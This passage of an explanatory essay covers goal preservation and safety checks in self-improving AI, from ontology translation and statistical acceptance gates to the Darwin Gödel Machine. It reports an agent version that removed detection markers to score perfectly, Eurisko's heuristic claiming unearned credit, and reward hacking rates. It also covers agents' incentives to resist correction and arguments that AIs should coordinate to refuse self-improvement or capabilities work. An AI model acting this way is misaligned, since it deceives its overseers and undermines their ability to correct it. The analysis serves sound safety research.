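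The 2016 theorem avoids this problem because its utility functions score sequences of actions and observations, which mean the same thing under any model. De Blanc considers a similar approach, defining the goal entirely by what the agent perceives, but rejects it because designers care about changes in the world, and a reward signal is only a stand-in for them that the agent may manipulate. A goal about inputs therefore survives a change of model but gives the agent a reason to use a delusion box. Defining the goal in terms of the world removes that reason, but a new model can then leave the goal undefined.

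De Blanc repairs this by translating states of the new model into states of the old one. If φ is the translation and U is the old utility function, a new state s has utility U(φ(s)). When the match is uncertain, φ gives probabilities for several old states. An algorithm searches for translations in both directions that make the two models' predictions match as closely as possible, both for the effects of actions and for what the agent will see.

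The test case was an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It then discovers that there are five. The best translation from ten runs matched the new right-hand end with the old one, so the agent's goal was preserved as most people would expect. The new middle position had no clear counterpart, and the algorithm split it about evenly between the two old inner positions. If the goal had been to stand in the second position from the left, the new middle position would have received about half the utility, and there is no way to tell from the original goal whether that is right.

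The method works only for models with finitely many states, and it takes too much computation for large ones. It also assumes that the agent's sensors and available actions stay the same. De Blanc describes it as ad hoc and presents it as a starting point for work on the subject.

The choice of translation can also determine whether a safety rule still holds. Suppose the purchasing agent starts to model its spending as a continuous flow of supplies, with no separate orders. A $90 monthly subscription could translate into twelve orders of $90, which the $100 limit allows, or into one order of $1,080, which it forbids. The rule was written for a model with separate orders, so it doesn't specify which translation is correct.

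### A successor with a different goal

In the model behind the 2016 theorem, an agent gets exactly the next policy it selects. An AI that improves itself by training a neural network has much less control over the result. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that this gives a capable AI a reason not to improve itself. If an agent protects its goals and cannot be sure that a more capable successor will share them, the successor threatens it in the same way that advanced AI threatens people.

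Copying the training objective into the successor does not ensure that it will share the first system's goals, because a system may learn a goal that only resembles its objective. Salib cites an experiment in which a system earned reward for opening chests with keys. During training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When researchers tested the system with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it could not use. Similarly, an AI trained to make paper clips might come to value bending metal. If it trained a successor on the same objective, the successor might find that casting clips is faster and come to value casting instead. The learned goals are spread over billions of weights, and the first AI cannot copy them unless it can read them.

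An exact copy avoids retraining but may still become a rival. If the original's goal is "maximize the metal that I bend", the copy's goal is to maximize the metal that it bends itself, so it competes with the original for the same metal.

Salib expects AI systems to understand this danger first, then become able to improve themselves, and only later become able to give a successor the right goal. Salib predicts that progress will level off for a time at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way", and thinks AI systems could coordinate to hold back, for example by showing each other their code.

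Critics have attacked several steps of this argument. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues instead that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, because greater intelligence helps with almost any goal. Some improvements, such as faster processors or a better model of the world, carry little risk to the goal. Salib accepts that faster hardware is fairly low-risk, but suspects that even a large increase in speed could produce new goals. Simple goals may also be easier to pass on than complicated ones, in which case an AI with a crude and dangerous goal would have less reason to hold back from improving itself than one with humane values.

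An AI could also proceed in small steps. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* suggests that AI systems might first build a slightly more capable successor that they can still trust, using the same training methods that worked for people. This is plausible for one step, but the risks add up over many. If each successor has a 95% chance of sharing the previous one's goal, the chance that ten in a row do is about 60%. Backups offer limited protection, because a successor with a different goal would have a reason to stop anyone from restoring the old version.

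An AI that fully understands the danger of building a successor with a different goal may still decide to take the risk. Suppose it expects to achieve 10 units of its goal by itself, 100 through a successor that shares the goal, and nothing through one that does not. It should build the successor if the chance of a shared goal is above 10%. If it expects its developers to replace it soon, so that it can achieve only 1 unit by itself, the threshold falls to 1%. The drive to protect a goal is therefore weaker than an invariant, because an agent that maximizes expected utility will risk changing its goal when doing so has the higher expected utility.

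An AI may not get to decide whether to build a successor. Companies already use their current models to help build the next ones, and they could retrain a model that refused. If 99 out of 100 AI systems declined, the hundredth could still build one. Salib's argument may describe a real incentive, but designers cannot rely on it to keep a system's goal fixed. *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* argues that AI systems should decline to help build more capable ones, and suggests that they may have different abilities or incentives from people, who find it hard to coordinate on stopping.

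### Keeping the wrong goal

An agent that protects its utility function also protects the mistakes in it. The Gödel machine that buys discounted goods nobody needs, for example, would reject a repair to that habit. A realistic agent also has a reason to stop people from making the repair. If, measured by its current utility function, it earns 0.8 per step now and would earn 0.3 after the correction, it would give up as much as 0.5 per step to prevent the correction.

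Everitt and colleagues list two further drawbacks. Designers may want the utility function to improve as the agent learns what people value. If each complaint from staff changes the function, the agent can foresee that later versions will pursue something else, so it has a reason to rewrite itself to stop learning. Designers may also want the agent to explore. If it places 5% of its orders with randomly chosen suppliers and expects those orders to lose money, it has a reason to remove the exploration code, even though exploring might have shown that its beliefs about suppliers were wrong.

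A fixed goal can allow corrections if it refers to what people want. The utility function then stays the same, and the agent treats a correction as evidence about how to satisfy it. Stuart Russell and collaborators showed that an agent that is uncertain about a person's goal can have a reason to let that person switch it off. For example, suppose a plan is worth 10 if the company wants it and −20 if not, and the agent thinks there is a 70% chance that the company wants it. Going ahead without asking is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. If the company can veto the plan and always judges correctly, asking first is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7.

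The incentive weakens as the agent becomes more confident. At 99% confidence, going ahead is worth 9.7 and asking a perfect judge is worth 9.9. If the company wrongly vetoes 3% of the plans it would have wanted, asking is worth about 9.6, and by its own estimate the agent does better to ignore the veto. That estimate depends on the agent's beliefs about the company, so a rewrite that makes the agent overconfident can remove its reason to accept correction without changing the utility function.

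## Testing each change: error rates and capacity limits

Most changes to a large neural network come without a proof that they preserve any invariant, so designers test them instead. Suppose the purchasing company's checker tries each rewrite on sample orders, and each change it accepts has an independent 0.1% chance of breaking the invariant. After 1,000 accepted changes, the chance that none of them has broken the invariant is about 37%, as with the Gödel machine's thousand theorems that were each 99.9% certain. After 5,000 changes, it is below 1%.

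For a 95% chance of no false acceptance in 1,000 changes, the company needs a checker with a false acceptance rate of about 0.005% per change. Confirming that rate would take about 60,000 trial rewrites without a mistake, because n trials without a mistake show with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 3/n. The trial rewrites would also have to resemble the ones the agent later proposes.

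If the checker's error rate is constant, however low, and the system keeps proposing unsafe changes, one will eventually get through. The checker can avoid this by becoming stricter as the number of changes grows.

### Spending an error budget

The statistical Gödel machine of Wu and colleagues does this with a fixed error budget. The designers choose a total, such as 5%, and divide it among all the tests the system will ever run. One way is to allow test number k an error probability of

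αₖ = 0.05/(k(k + 1)).

The kth test may wrongly pass a bad candidate with probability at most 0.05/(k(k + 1)), which is 2.5% for the first test, 0.83% for the second and 0.045% for the tenth. Because 1/(k(k + 1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), the limits for the first n tests add up to 0.05 × (1 − 1/(n + 1)), which is always below 5%. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances, so the system has at most a 5% chance of ever accepting a bad candidate, however many it tests.

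This argument does not require the tests to be independent, which matters because each accepted change affects what the system proposes next. A rejected candidate also uses up its allowance, because otherwise the system could keep retesting a bad candidate until it passed by chance.

Each test needs fresh data, because the candidate that scores best on the development data may have won by luck. The system freezes that candidate and compares it with the current version on newly drawn examples. One version of the test works like a series of bets. A gambler starts with $1 and repeatedly stakes part of the money on the candidate doing better than the current version on the next example. If the candidate is no better on average, the gambler has at most a 2.5% chance of ever reaching $40. A test that allows a 2.5% chance of wrongly accepting a candidate can therefore accept it as soon as the balance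 reaches $40, no matter how often the system checks the balance.

A candidate is "bad" here if it does no better than the current version on a score the designers chose, so there is a 95% probability that the score never falls. This is an invariant, but it is misspecified unless the score measures safety. An agent may also raise its score without solving the problem the score is meant to measure, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did.

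Requiring each change to be an improvement does prevent one kind of drift. If a regulator approves any update to medical software that is not much worse than the last one, small losses can add up, a problem known as bio-creep. Wu and colleagues credit earlier work by Feng, Emerson and Simon on rules for approving medical software updates.

In the main experiment, a program that calculated integrals adjusted how finely it divided the interval. Its score was the share of 36 problems it solved to a required accuracy. The experiment had 2,000 trials of 40 proposed changes each. One system accepted any change that improved results on eight sampled problems, and it made at least one bad change in 76.5% of the trials. The statistical Gödel machine made no bad changes and had an average final score of 77.7%, compared with 75.8% for the other system, but it needed 8.9 times as many evaluations.

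The budget itself contributed little to this result. A rule that tested every candidate at a constant 5% level also made no mistakes, used fewer resources and ended with a slightly higher score. When the researchers required more accurate integrals, even the eight-problem rule made no mistakes.

In simulations with noisier measurements, the budget did cut the share of trials with a bad change, from between 3.4% and 4.0% to at most 0.2%. However, almost all the bad changes it prevented would have had no effect, and the system ended with lower scores in all four settings because it missed useful improvements. In one calculation, the test detected a small but real improvement 28.7% of the time at the 5% level, but only 4.6% at the level allowed for the tenth candidate.

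Wu and colleagues also trained an image classifier in this way. The first proposal, a lower learning rate, raised accuracy by 11.9 percentage points on 25,000 fresh draws, and the system adopted it. The second scored 0.4 points higher in development but slightly lower on fresh draws, so the system rejected it. These decisions show that the procedure can run on a real learning system, but two are too few to estimate its error rate over hundreds of changes. The researchers now treat their earlier, longer runs as exploratory because the records do not show that the accepted changes passed a valid test.

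As the allowances shrink, detecting the same improvement takes more evidence. Wu and colleagues prove that if the evidence from any one test can favour a candidate only up to a fixed limit, the expected number of accepted changes is finite. To keep improving forever, the system has to gather stronger evidence over time.

### How much improvement a strict gate allows

A similar trade-off is the subject of work by Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*. A gate accepts or rejects each proposed change. Let δₙ be the probability that it accepts proposal n if that proposal is unsafe, and TPRₙ (the true positive rate) the probability that it accepts the proposal if it is safe. Safe self-improvement then has two requirements:

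Σδₙ < ∞ and ΣTPRₙ = ∞.

A gate that tests each change must keep the expected number of false acceptances finite, even if every proposal is unsafe. It must also let the number of accepted safe changes grow without limit. A gate that rejects everything meets the first requirement but not the second.

Suppose the gate sees only a summary of each change, such as a set of test results, and that safe and unsafe changes can produce the same summaries. Let P⁺ and P⁻ be the distributions of summaries for safe and unsafe changes, and let A be the set of summaries that the gate accepts. For each summary x, let f(x) be how many times likelier x is for a safe change than for an unsafe one. Then

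TPR = P⁺(A) = ∫_A f dP⁻.

Hölder's inequality, a standard limit on the integral of a product, gives for any number α above 1

TPR ≤ (∫ f^α dP⁻)^(1/α) × P⁻(A)^(1 − 1/α).

P⁻(A) is the false acceptance rate δ. The first factor depends on how much the two distributions overlap but not on the gate. Writing C for that factor and β for 1 − 1/α gives

TPR ≤ C·δ^β.

A gate that reduces δ towards zero therefore also reduces its acceptance rate for safe changes towards zero. Since β is below 1, the limit on TPR falls more slowly than δ, but often still too fast for the gate to keep accepting safe changes indefinitely. For two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means 1 apart, α = 3 gives a C of about 2.72 and a β of 2/3. If the gate allows δₙ = 0.05/n², its false acceptance rates add up to about 0.08 over all n. Its acceptance rate for safe changes is at most 0.37/n^(4/3), which adds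 up to about 1.33. Even if every proposal were safe, the gate would accept fewer than two on average, however long it ran.

Scrivens proves that the two requirements cannot both hold when δₙ falls at least as fast as 1/nᵖ for some p above 1, provided the distributions overlap enough. The result does not cover every δₙ with a finite sum. For example, 1/(n·ln²n) has a finite sum but falls so slowly that the best possible gate may satisfy both requirements.

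A second result gives the maximum number of changes any gate can accept from a fixed number of proposals. Suppose the gate scores each proposal, and the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0 for unsafe changes and 1 for safe ones. If the gate judges a million proposals with a total budget of 1, it may accept one unsafe change in a million, which requires a threshold of 4.75. A safe change must then score 3.75 standard deviations above its own average to pass, which has a probability of 0.0000872. The gate would accept about 87 of a million safe proposals, and no other gate that sees the same scores can do better with this budget.

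The gate would accept 87 safe changes only if all the proposals were safe, and would use its full budget only if all were unsafe. If half are safe, it accepts an average of about 44 safe changes and 0.5 unsafe ones. A total budget of 1 is also generous, because a million unsafe proposals would leave only a 37% chance of no false acceptance, as in the example at the start of the section. With a budget of 0.05, the gate would accept about 8 safe changes instead of 87.

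The result depends heavily on the separation, which is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The same calculation with other separations gives:

| Separation | Safe changes accepted per million |
|---|---|
| 0.09 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 87 |
| 3 | 39,800 |
| 5 | 597,000 |

Scrivens reports separations of only 0.059 to 0.091 in three physical systems. A gate with a separation that small can hardly tell safe changes from unsafe ones. But the separation depends on the evidence as well as the system. If a gate averages 25 independent measurements that each have a separation of 1, the noise falls by a factor of five and the separation rises to 5. The gate can then accept about 60% of safe changes while letting through one in a million unsafe ones. The ceiling of 87 applies to a gate that never gathers more or better evidence.

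Repeated measurement removes only random noise. If none of the company's tests includes express delivery, running them 25 times will not expose a rewrite that adds the delivery charge too late, because safe and unsafe rewrites give the same results on those tests.

The theorem also assumes continuous changes to numerical parameters. A coding agent edits text, and nobody has shown that safe and unsafe edits overlap in the way the proof requires. The theorem's basic form assumes that proposals always come from the same two distributions, although a self-improving system will probably propose different changes after a thousand generations. Scrivens extends the theorem to changing distributions, but only for budgets that shrink faster.

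### Staying close to a verified version

Scrivens proposes to avoid the limit by accepting only changes within a proven distance of a version known to be safe. Suppose engineers have verified that a robot controller stays at least a distance m from every obstacle in a list of scenarios. They also know a Lipschitz constant L, which means that changing the controller's parameters by an amount s moves the robot's path by at most L·s. Any change smaller than m/L then moves the path by less than m, so the robot cannot hit any of the obstacles in those scenarios.

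The gate only has to measure how far a proposal is from the verified version. For a controller with 240 parameters, L was 13.75 and the permitted distance was 0.0208, giving a margin m of about 0.29. All 200 test changes within that distance were safe. If m and L are correct, the false acceptance rate is zero and there is no error budget to use up.

Scrivens presents this as the difference between classifying changes and verifying them, but the distance gate is also a yes-or-no rule. The limit doesn't apply to it because it checks the parameters directly, and the engineers have found a region of parameters that contains no unsafe changes. The theorem assumes that no such region exists in the gate's inputs. The purchasing company's original checker works for the same reason.

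A system confined to a small region cannot improve very much, even if its gate accepts a million changes, because every accepted version lies within m/L of the first one. Moving the centre of the region to a newer version does not help by itself. If the newer version is half the permitted distance from the old centre, the engineers can be sure of only half the original margin, so the new region is half as wide and lies inside the old one. To go further, they have to verify the newer version separately, which takes the effort the gate was supposed to save.

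Scrivens also tried the method on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights. Scrivens added 147,456 adjustable weights, trained them briefly and then made random changes to them. A changed model counted as safe if its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice the trained value of 16.3. All 50 changes inside the permitted distance were safe, and the gate had an estimated true positive rate of 35%.

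The zero false acceptance rate depends on a value of L that the experiment estimated but did not prove. The experiment measured how perplexity changed along 100 random directions and multiplied the result by five, which gave 0.168. Random directions are a poor way to find the worst case in a space of 147,456 dimensions, because a typical one has only about 1/384 of its length (one over the square root of 147,456) along any particular direction. If perplexity rose steeply in one direction alone, even the most sensitive of 100 probes would usually show less than a hundredth of the true slope, and multiplying by five would not make up the difference. Training could still find that direction, because its steps are not random.

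The test also provides little evidence about where the boundary should be. The formula m/L gives a permitted distance of about 97, but the experiment capped it at 2.53, half the length of the vector of adjustable weights. Within that cap, the smallest remaining margin was 16.26 out of 16.31, so no change came close to being unsafe. Beyond it, 92 of 100 changes were still safe.

Scrivens derives a value of L for such models by mathematical analysis, but it is so conservative that the safe region has room for only about 3.5 training steps in GPT-2 and 2.3 in a model with the dimensions of Qwen-7B. Better analysis could enlarge these regions, but it would not fix the definition of safety, since a model can become more willing to help with fraud while predicting text just as well as before. Staying away from obstacles is a reasonable safety condition for a robot, and engineers can measure it,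 but nobody has a comparable formula for harmful behaviour in a language model from which to calculate a margin.

### The two-gate rule

Another approach limits how complicated the system can become. In *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) ask when an agent that rewrites itself can still learn reliably from data. They call a family of models learnable if designers can say in advance how many examples are enough to get close to the best model in the family, whatever distribution the examples come from.

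This depends on the family's capacity, measured by its VC dimension, which is the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible way. For example, rules of the form "approve any price below x" can approve or reject a single price, but none can approve the higher of two prices and reject the lower, so the family's VC dimension is 1. A family that can label 1,000 invoices in every possible way can fit any set of past decisions about them perfectly, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the chosen rule will judge the next invoice correctly.

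By the main theorem, an agent that rewrites itself keeps its learning guarantee if and only if the set of all models it could reach has finite capacity. If that capacity is K, roughly K/ε² examples are enough to estimate every reachable model's error to within ε. If it is infinite, no fixed number of examples is enough for every distribution.

Limiting the capacity of each version separately is not enough. A version that can represent only one rule has zero capacity, but an agent that can rewrite itself into any such version can reach every possible rule. The revised paper applies the condition to the whole collection of versions, whereas an earlier draft applied it to each version separately.

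Wang and colleagues turn the theorem into a rule with two gates. A change must pass both:

- **Validation:** The error on a held-out validation set must fall by at least 2ε + τ, where τ is a margin that the designers choose.
- **Capacity:** The new version must belong to a family, fixed in advance, with a capacity of at most K.

Here ε is large enough that, with high probability, the validation error of every model in the family is within ε of its true error. Suppose ε is 2 percentage points, τ is 1 point, and the current version has a validation error of 20%. A new version must then have a validation error of 15% or lower. The current version's true error is at least 18% and the new version's is at most 17%, so the change lowers the true error by at least 1 point.

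Because ε applies to all the models in the family at once, designers can use the same validation set to test any number of changes. If there is a 5% chance that the set is misleading, that chance is still 5% after a million changes. The rule keeps errors from accumulating without making later tests stricter, provided the designers fix the family and the thresholds before they see the validation data.

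The capacity gate makes this possible, but it requires a lot of data. Ignoring constant factors, ε is about √(K/n) for capacity K and n validation examples. A family with a capacity of 1,000 needs about 2.5 million examples to reduce ε to 2 percentage points. For a standard type of neural network with W weights, a common upper bound on capacity grows like W·log W. With a million weights, that bound is about 14 million, which would require about 35 billion validation examples for the same ε.

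The agent also runs out of permitted changes, because each accepted change must reduce the true error by at least τ. If the error starts at 20%, the best model in the family has an error of 5%, and τ is 1 percentage point, the rule can accept at most 15 changes. The designers can raise the cap as they collect more data, but then they have a separate guarantee for each amount of data instead of one that covers the agent's whole future.

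Learning can still succeed without the guarantee. Large neural networks routinely do well on new data even though they could memorize their training examples. Wang and colleagues reply that one such network may work well, but an agent that keeps expanding its capacity over hundreds of rewrites accumulates risk. That is possible, but their evidence is thin. The earlier draft reported a simulation in which an agent with unlimited growth ended with a test loss of 0.409, versus 0.350 with a capacity limit. The revised paper has no experiments, and its theorems about agents that destroy their own ability to learn assume a utility function that directly rewards extra capacity, which few designers would choose.

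*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, by the same researchers, includes a toy experiment on a related limit. They trained one version of a classifier up to a fixed amount of updating and another well beyond it. Accuracy was similar, at 91.7% and 91.5%, but the gap between test loss and training loss was 0.030 in the first version and 0.058 in the second. They then gave both versions the same small set of corrections. Accuracy on other examples of the corrected kind rose by 0.50 percentage points in the first version and 0.44 in the second. The researchers see this as a sign that a system can keep its skills while becoming harder to correct. Both differences are smaller than the variation they report, so the experiment is more an illustration of the idea than evidence for it.

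The two-gate rule preserves accuracy and the ability to learn, but it does not by itself preserve safety. An agent can predict prices better after every rewrite and still overspend. To test for safety, the designers would need to measure validation error on safety decisions, such as which orders to refuse, using correct labels. Wang and colleagues also require that the agent either cannot change the gates or can change them only in ways that preserve the same capacity limit. Otherwise, a single rewrite could raise the limit.

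### Scoring drift with a learned detector

*SAHOO* combines explicit constraints with a learned estimate of how far a system has drifted from its starting point. Its Goal Drift Index is a weighted sum of four differences between a model's first response and its current one:

- meaning, measured by the distance between numerical representations of the two texts (weight 0.38)
- the statistical distribution of recent responses (0.29)
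- structure, such as length, lists and blocks of code (0.21)
- vocabulary (0.12)

The researchers calibrated the index on 18 tasks, each with three rounds of improvement. They chose the weights that best matched human judgements of whether a response had drifted, and set a threshold of 0.44, above which the process should stop. Comparing each response with the first one is sensible, because a detector that compared it only with the previous response could miss a long series of small changes.

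In the main experiment, an eight-billion-parameter language model, Qwen3-8B, repeatedly revised its answers to 189 tasks for up to 20 rounds. There were 63 tasks from each of three benchmarks:

| Domain | Quality before | Quality after | Average drift | Constraint violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.672 | 0.795 | 0.320 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 0.689 | 0.805 | 0.330 | 0 |
| Truthfulness | 0.678 | 0.704 | 0.354 | 170 |

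More than half of the violations in the truthfulness tasks were fabrications, and another 28% were overconfident claims. The constraints on code, such as valid syntax and no forbidden imports, are much easier for a program to check.

When a revision breaks constraints, the system lists them in the next prompt and instructs the model to fix the violations. The hard stop applies only when the constraint score falls to zero, whereas a single failed check would block a revision in the purchasing example. This feedback may reduce violations, but it lets the system leave the safe region without guaranteeing that the next round will bring it back.

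The drift index can also miss the changes that matter most and flag harmless ones. Suppose the purchasing agent rewrites its spending policy and changes "$100" to "$1,000". The wording and layout stay almost the same, so the four differences might be 0.02 for meaning, 0.05 for distribution, 0 for structure and 0.05 for vocabulary. The index would be about 0.03, and the detector would allow this dangerous change. If the agent instead reformats a paragraph as a bulleted list without changing the rules, the differences might be 0.1, 0.6, 1 and 0.5. The index would be about 0.48, and the detector would stop the revision.

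Better training data could correct this particular mistake, but the 18 tasks the detector learned from cover very few kinds of drift. *SAHOO* acknowledges that new tasks or model types require recalibration, and that staying close to the original model does not make the system safe if that model is already misaligned.

The results don't show how much the safeguards contributed, because the researchers did not run the same tasks without them and only suggest that drift would probably have been higher. Some of the figures also conflict. For example, *SAHOO* gives the share of tasks that reached a stable result as both 27.5% and 91.5%. The experiment also did not test whether the detector works when a system changes its own weights, because the model was revising answers in response to prompts and its weights stayed the same.

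## The Darwin Gödel Machine and the removed markers

A test can protect an invariant only if its score measures the right property. In one experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code, one version of the agent earned a perfect score by removing the evidence the test relied on. Zhang and colleagues built the system in 2025 as a practical counterpart to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, using benchmark tests instead of proofs.

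### How the system works

The agent consists of a language model and a Python program that gives the model its instructions and tools. The first version had two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing and editing files. Because the agent is partly a program, improving it is a coding task. Zhang and colleagues therefore assume that as an agent gets better at coding, it also gets better at rewriting itself.

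Each iteration has four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier versions. It favours versions with high scores and few children, but gives every version some chance.
2. The parent examines the logs of its own benchmark attempts, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code, which produces a new version.
3. The new version attempts ten coding tasks, and more if it does well.
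4. If the new version runs and can still edit a codebase, it joins the archive. Otherwise the system discards it.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's only invariant is the ability to keep editing code. A new version does not have to beat its parent, and two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents. The statistical Gödel machine would have rejected both. The Darwin Gödel Machine can tolerate such steps because it keeps an archive, so a worse version does not replace a better one, but this helps only if the score shows which version is worse.

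After 80 iterations, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. These results matched or beat those of good hand-designed open-source agents of the time.

The designers held several things fixed:

- **The language model:** Its weights were frozen, so the agent could change only the program around it.
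- **The archive and selection rules:** The agent could not change how the system chose parents or which versions it kept.
- **The tests:** The benchmark tasks and the scoring stayed outside the agent's code.
- **The sandbox:** Every version ran in an isolated environment with time limits and restricted access to the web.

Zhang and colleagues kept the archive and selection rules fixed to save computing power, and suggested that future work could let the agent edit them. The agent could change the rest of its program, including the code that recorded which tools it had used.

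### The hallucination experiment

When its input became very long, the language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text without calling the tool. In one log it reported that six tests of a database component had passed in 0.001 seconds and described what each had verified, although none of them had run. Sakana AI, which helped develop the system, adds in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that invented logs became part of the agent's working context, so the agent later treated its code as having passed the tests.

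Zhang and colleagues tried to get the system to correct this fault in itself. They ran it for 150 iterations and scored each version on three SWE-bench tasks. They considered three enough because a version that fabricates tool use on one task will probably do so on others.

The Darwin Gödel Machine used special markers to detect invented tool use. Whenever the agent really used a tool, its code wrote markers into the log beside the tool's name, input and result. A marker in the model's own text therefore indicated that the model was imitating a log entry without using the tool.

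Each task was scored from 0 to 2. A version earned the first point if its log had no detected inventions. It could earn the second only if it had the first and used tools in every call to the model. This stopped a version from getting full marks by giving up tools altogether. The final score was the average over the three tasks.

Version 96 scored 1.67, consistent with scores of 2 on two tasks and 1 on another. Its ancestors had first improved the logging of tool use, which made invented tool calls easier to recognize. They then tried remedies such as deleting a reported tool call from the output if no call had taken place. Zhang and colleagues regard this as a real but partial solution.

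Version 114 reached the perfect score of 2.0 after only two modifications, but it did so by removing the markers, despite instructions not to change them, and did not solve the problem. The edit replaced three marked log entries with a single record that held the same information under ordinary labels. A comment in the new code read "Use structured format instead of text markers". The detector reported no inventions because it had no markers to find.

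Zhang and colleagues call this objective hacking, which means raising a score without achieving what it was meant to measure. They compare it to reward hacking in reinforcement learning and cite Goodhart's law, which the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

### Why the check failed

The scored property was misspecified. Zhang and colleagues wanted the agent to report only tool use that had happened, but the detector looked for certain marker strings in the model's text, so it would miss any imitation that lacked them. The text of version 114 contained no markers, so the detector worked as specified when it found none.

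The perfect score was a false acceptance by the standard of honest reporting. More test tasks would not have prevented it, because the detector would have found no markers in three thousand tasks either. A statistical test like Wu and colleagues' would only have given the wrong answer at a higher confidence level.

The agent also bypassed the check by changing its input. It could not see the code that searched for markers, but it could edit the file containing the code that wrote them. The purchasing checker has the same weakness if it reads the $100 limit from a settings file that the agent can change. The ban on touching the markers was itself an invariant about text. It was only an instruction in the experiment, but a program could have enforced it by comparing a few lines before and after each rewrite.

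The detector also relied on every real tool call leaving a marker, which was true of the first version but not of version 114. Unlike the supplier's switch to billing in pounds, this change came from the system itself.

Zhang and colleagues hid the checking functions from the agent while it modified itself, because they had found that objective hacking was more frequent when the agent could see them. They do not report how much more frequent. Version 114 appeared even with the functions hidden, so hiding them reduced objective hacking but did not eliminate it. An agent that cannot see a checking function can still change the function's input, and it can infer from an instruction to leave certain markers alone that those markers matter.

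### A better invariant

Locking the code that writes the markers would have blocked this particular edit. But the agent could then have told the model never to print a marker, or deleted markers from the model's text before the detector read it. Either change would have raised the score without stopping the model from inventing reports. The second would also closely resemble the genuine fix that led to version 96, which deletes the whole invented report rather than only the marker that reveals it.

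A better invariant would require every tool result the agent reports to match a call in a record the agent cannot write to. The sandbox could keep this record, since the agent's commands run inside it. In the database example, the agent reports six tests, but the record contains no command that could have run them. The mismatch shows up whatever format the agent uses for its own log.

This rule has gaps too. Enforcing it would require either a program that recognizes claims about tools in ordinary prose, which is difficult, or reports in a fixed format. The agent could also run a command that only prints "6 tests passed", and the record would then match its claim even though no tests had run. To catch that, the evaluator has to run the tests itself. An agent that never mentions a tool would also satisfy the rule, so the designers would still need a separate measure of useful work.

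Zhang and colleagues also consider giving a self-improving system written safety principles from the start, but note that it might not keep them. They suggest exploring an unmodifiable part of the system that can evaluate the rest and halt it. The marker experiment suggests that the evidence this part uses must also come from outside the agent's code. The experiment's evaluator was already outside that code, but its evidence was not, so an unmodifiable part that read the agent's own log could have approved version 114 too.

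### What one small experiment can show

The experiment shows that a self-modifying system can defeat a check in this way even when the check is hidden and the instructions forbid it. The failure took only two modifications, so it does not require a long period of drift.

The published accounts give very little evidence of how often the system removes the markers. Zhang and colleagues describe in detail one version that did so, from one run with one language model. Sakana AI mentions "some cases" without giving a number. A newer model might follow the instruction more reliably, or it might cheat in a way that is harder to spot.

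The experiment also does not show that the agent intended to deceive anyone. Judging by the comment in the code, the edit may have been routine tidying. The system favours high-scoring versions as parents whatever the reason for their scores, so an accidental edit of this kind can spread as easily as a deliberate one. Clearer instructions might prevent a misunderstanding, but the system would still select for high scores.

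The researchers caught the problem because the archive records every code change. This is an advantage of the design, though it depends on someone reading the changes. A perfect score after two modifications is likely to be inspected, but a version that cheated to reach 1.5 might have gone unnoticed.

Larger studies give some idea of how often scores mislead. An earlier version of *SpecBench* (2026) analysed thousands of runs in which agents repeatedly optimized code. The agents could see one set of evaluations, but a second, more realistic set was hidden from them. In 73.8% of attempts to speed up code for graphics processors and 46.8% of attempts at algorithm-design problems, the visible score improved without any gain on the hidden set. These agents were optimizing other programs rather than themselves, and some of the cases may be ordinary overfitting.

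Cheating can become less common as a system improves itself. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let a system called AIDE² rewrite its own research agent for eight days. The agent could see one set of scores, but the system accepted a rewrite only if it improved results on hidden data. On a kind of task not used in selection, the rate of reward hacking fell from 55% to 32% over the run, compared with 39% for an agent that people had developed over two years. Hidden scores may have helped, because tricks that raise only the visible score don't help a rewrite get accepted. But 32% is still high, and because the selection rule did not require less cheating, a later rewrite could reverse the improvement.

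### Eurisko's unearned credit

Self-modifying programs tampered with their own evaluations long before language models. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, began developing Eurisko in 1976. It used heuristics, or rules of thumb, and could apply them to one another to produce new ones. Each concept in the program had a number for its worth, up to about 1,000, and a record of who or what had created it.

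Eurisko was good at finding loopholes. It designed the fleet that won the 1981 US championship of Traveller, a science-fiction war game (Johnson, *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, 1984). Lenat gives an example in *EURISKO* (1983). Under the rules, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 aboard, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship.

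In the tournament this was what Lenat wanted. But one of the first heuristics Eurisko wrote, H59, exploited a similar loophole in the program's bookkeeping. Whenever the program made a promising conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Its worth quickly rose to 999, and Lenat could not at first see why.

H59 and version 114 could each write to the record used to score them, which let H59 add false credit for itself and version 114 remove evidence against itself. Lenat found this kind of cheating particularly hard to prevent because the heuristics had full access to Eurisko's code, including any safeguards he added. His solution was a small "meta-level" of protected code that the rest of the program could not modify, much like the unmodifiable part that Zhang and colleagues suggested four decades later.

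Protected bookkeeping does not stop every harmful change. Another Eurisko heuristic rated all machine-made heuristics as terrible and directed the program to delete them. It happened to be one of the first deleted. In a different order, the deletions could have erased much of what Eurisko had learned, even if nothing had tampered with a score.

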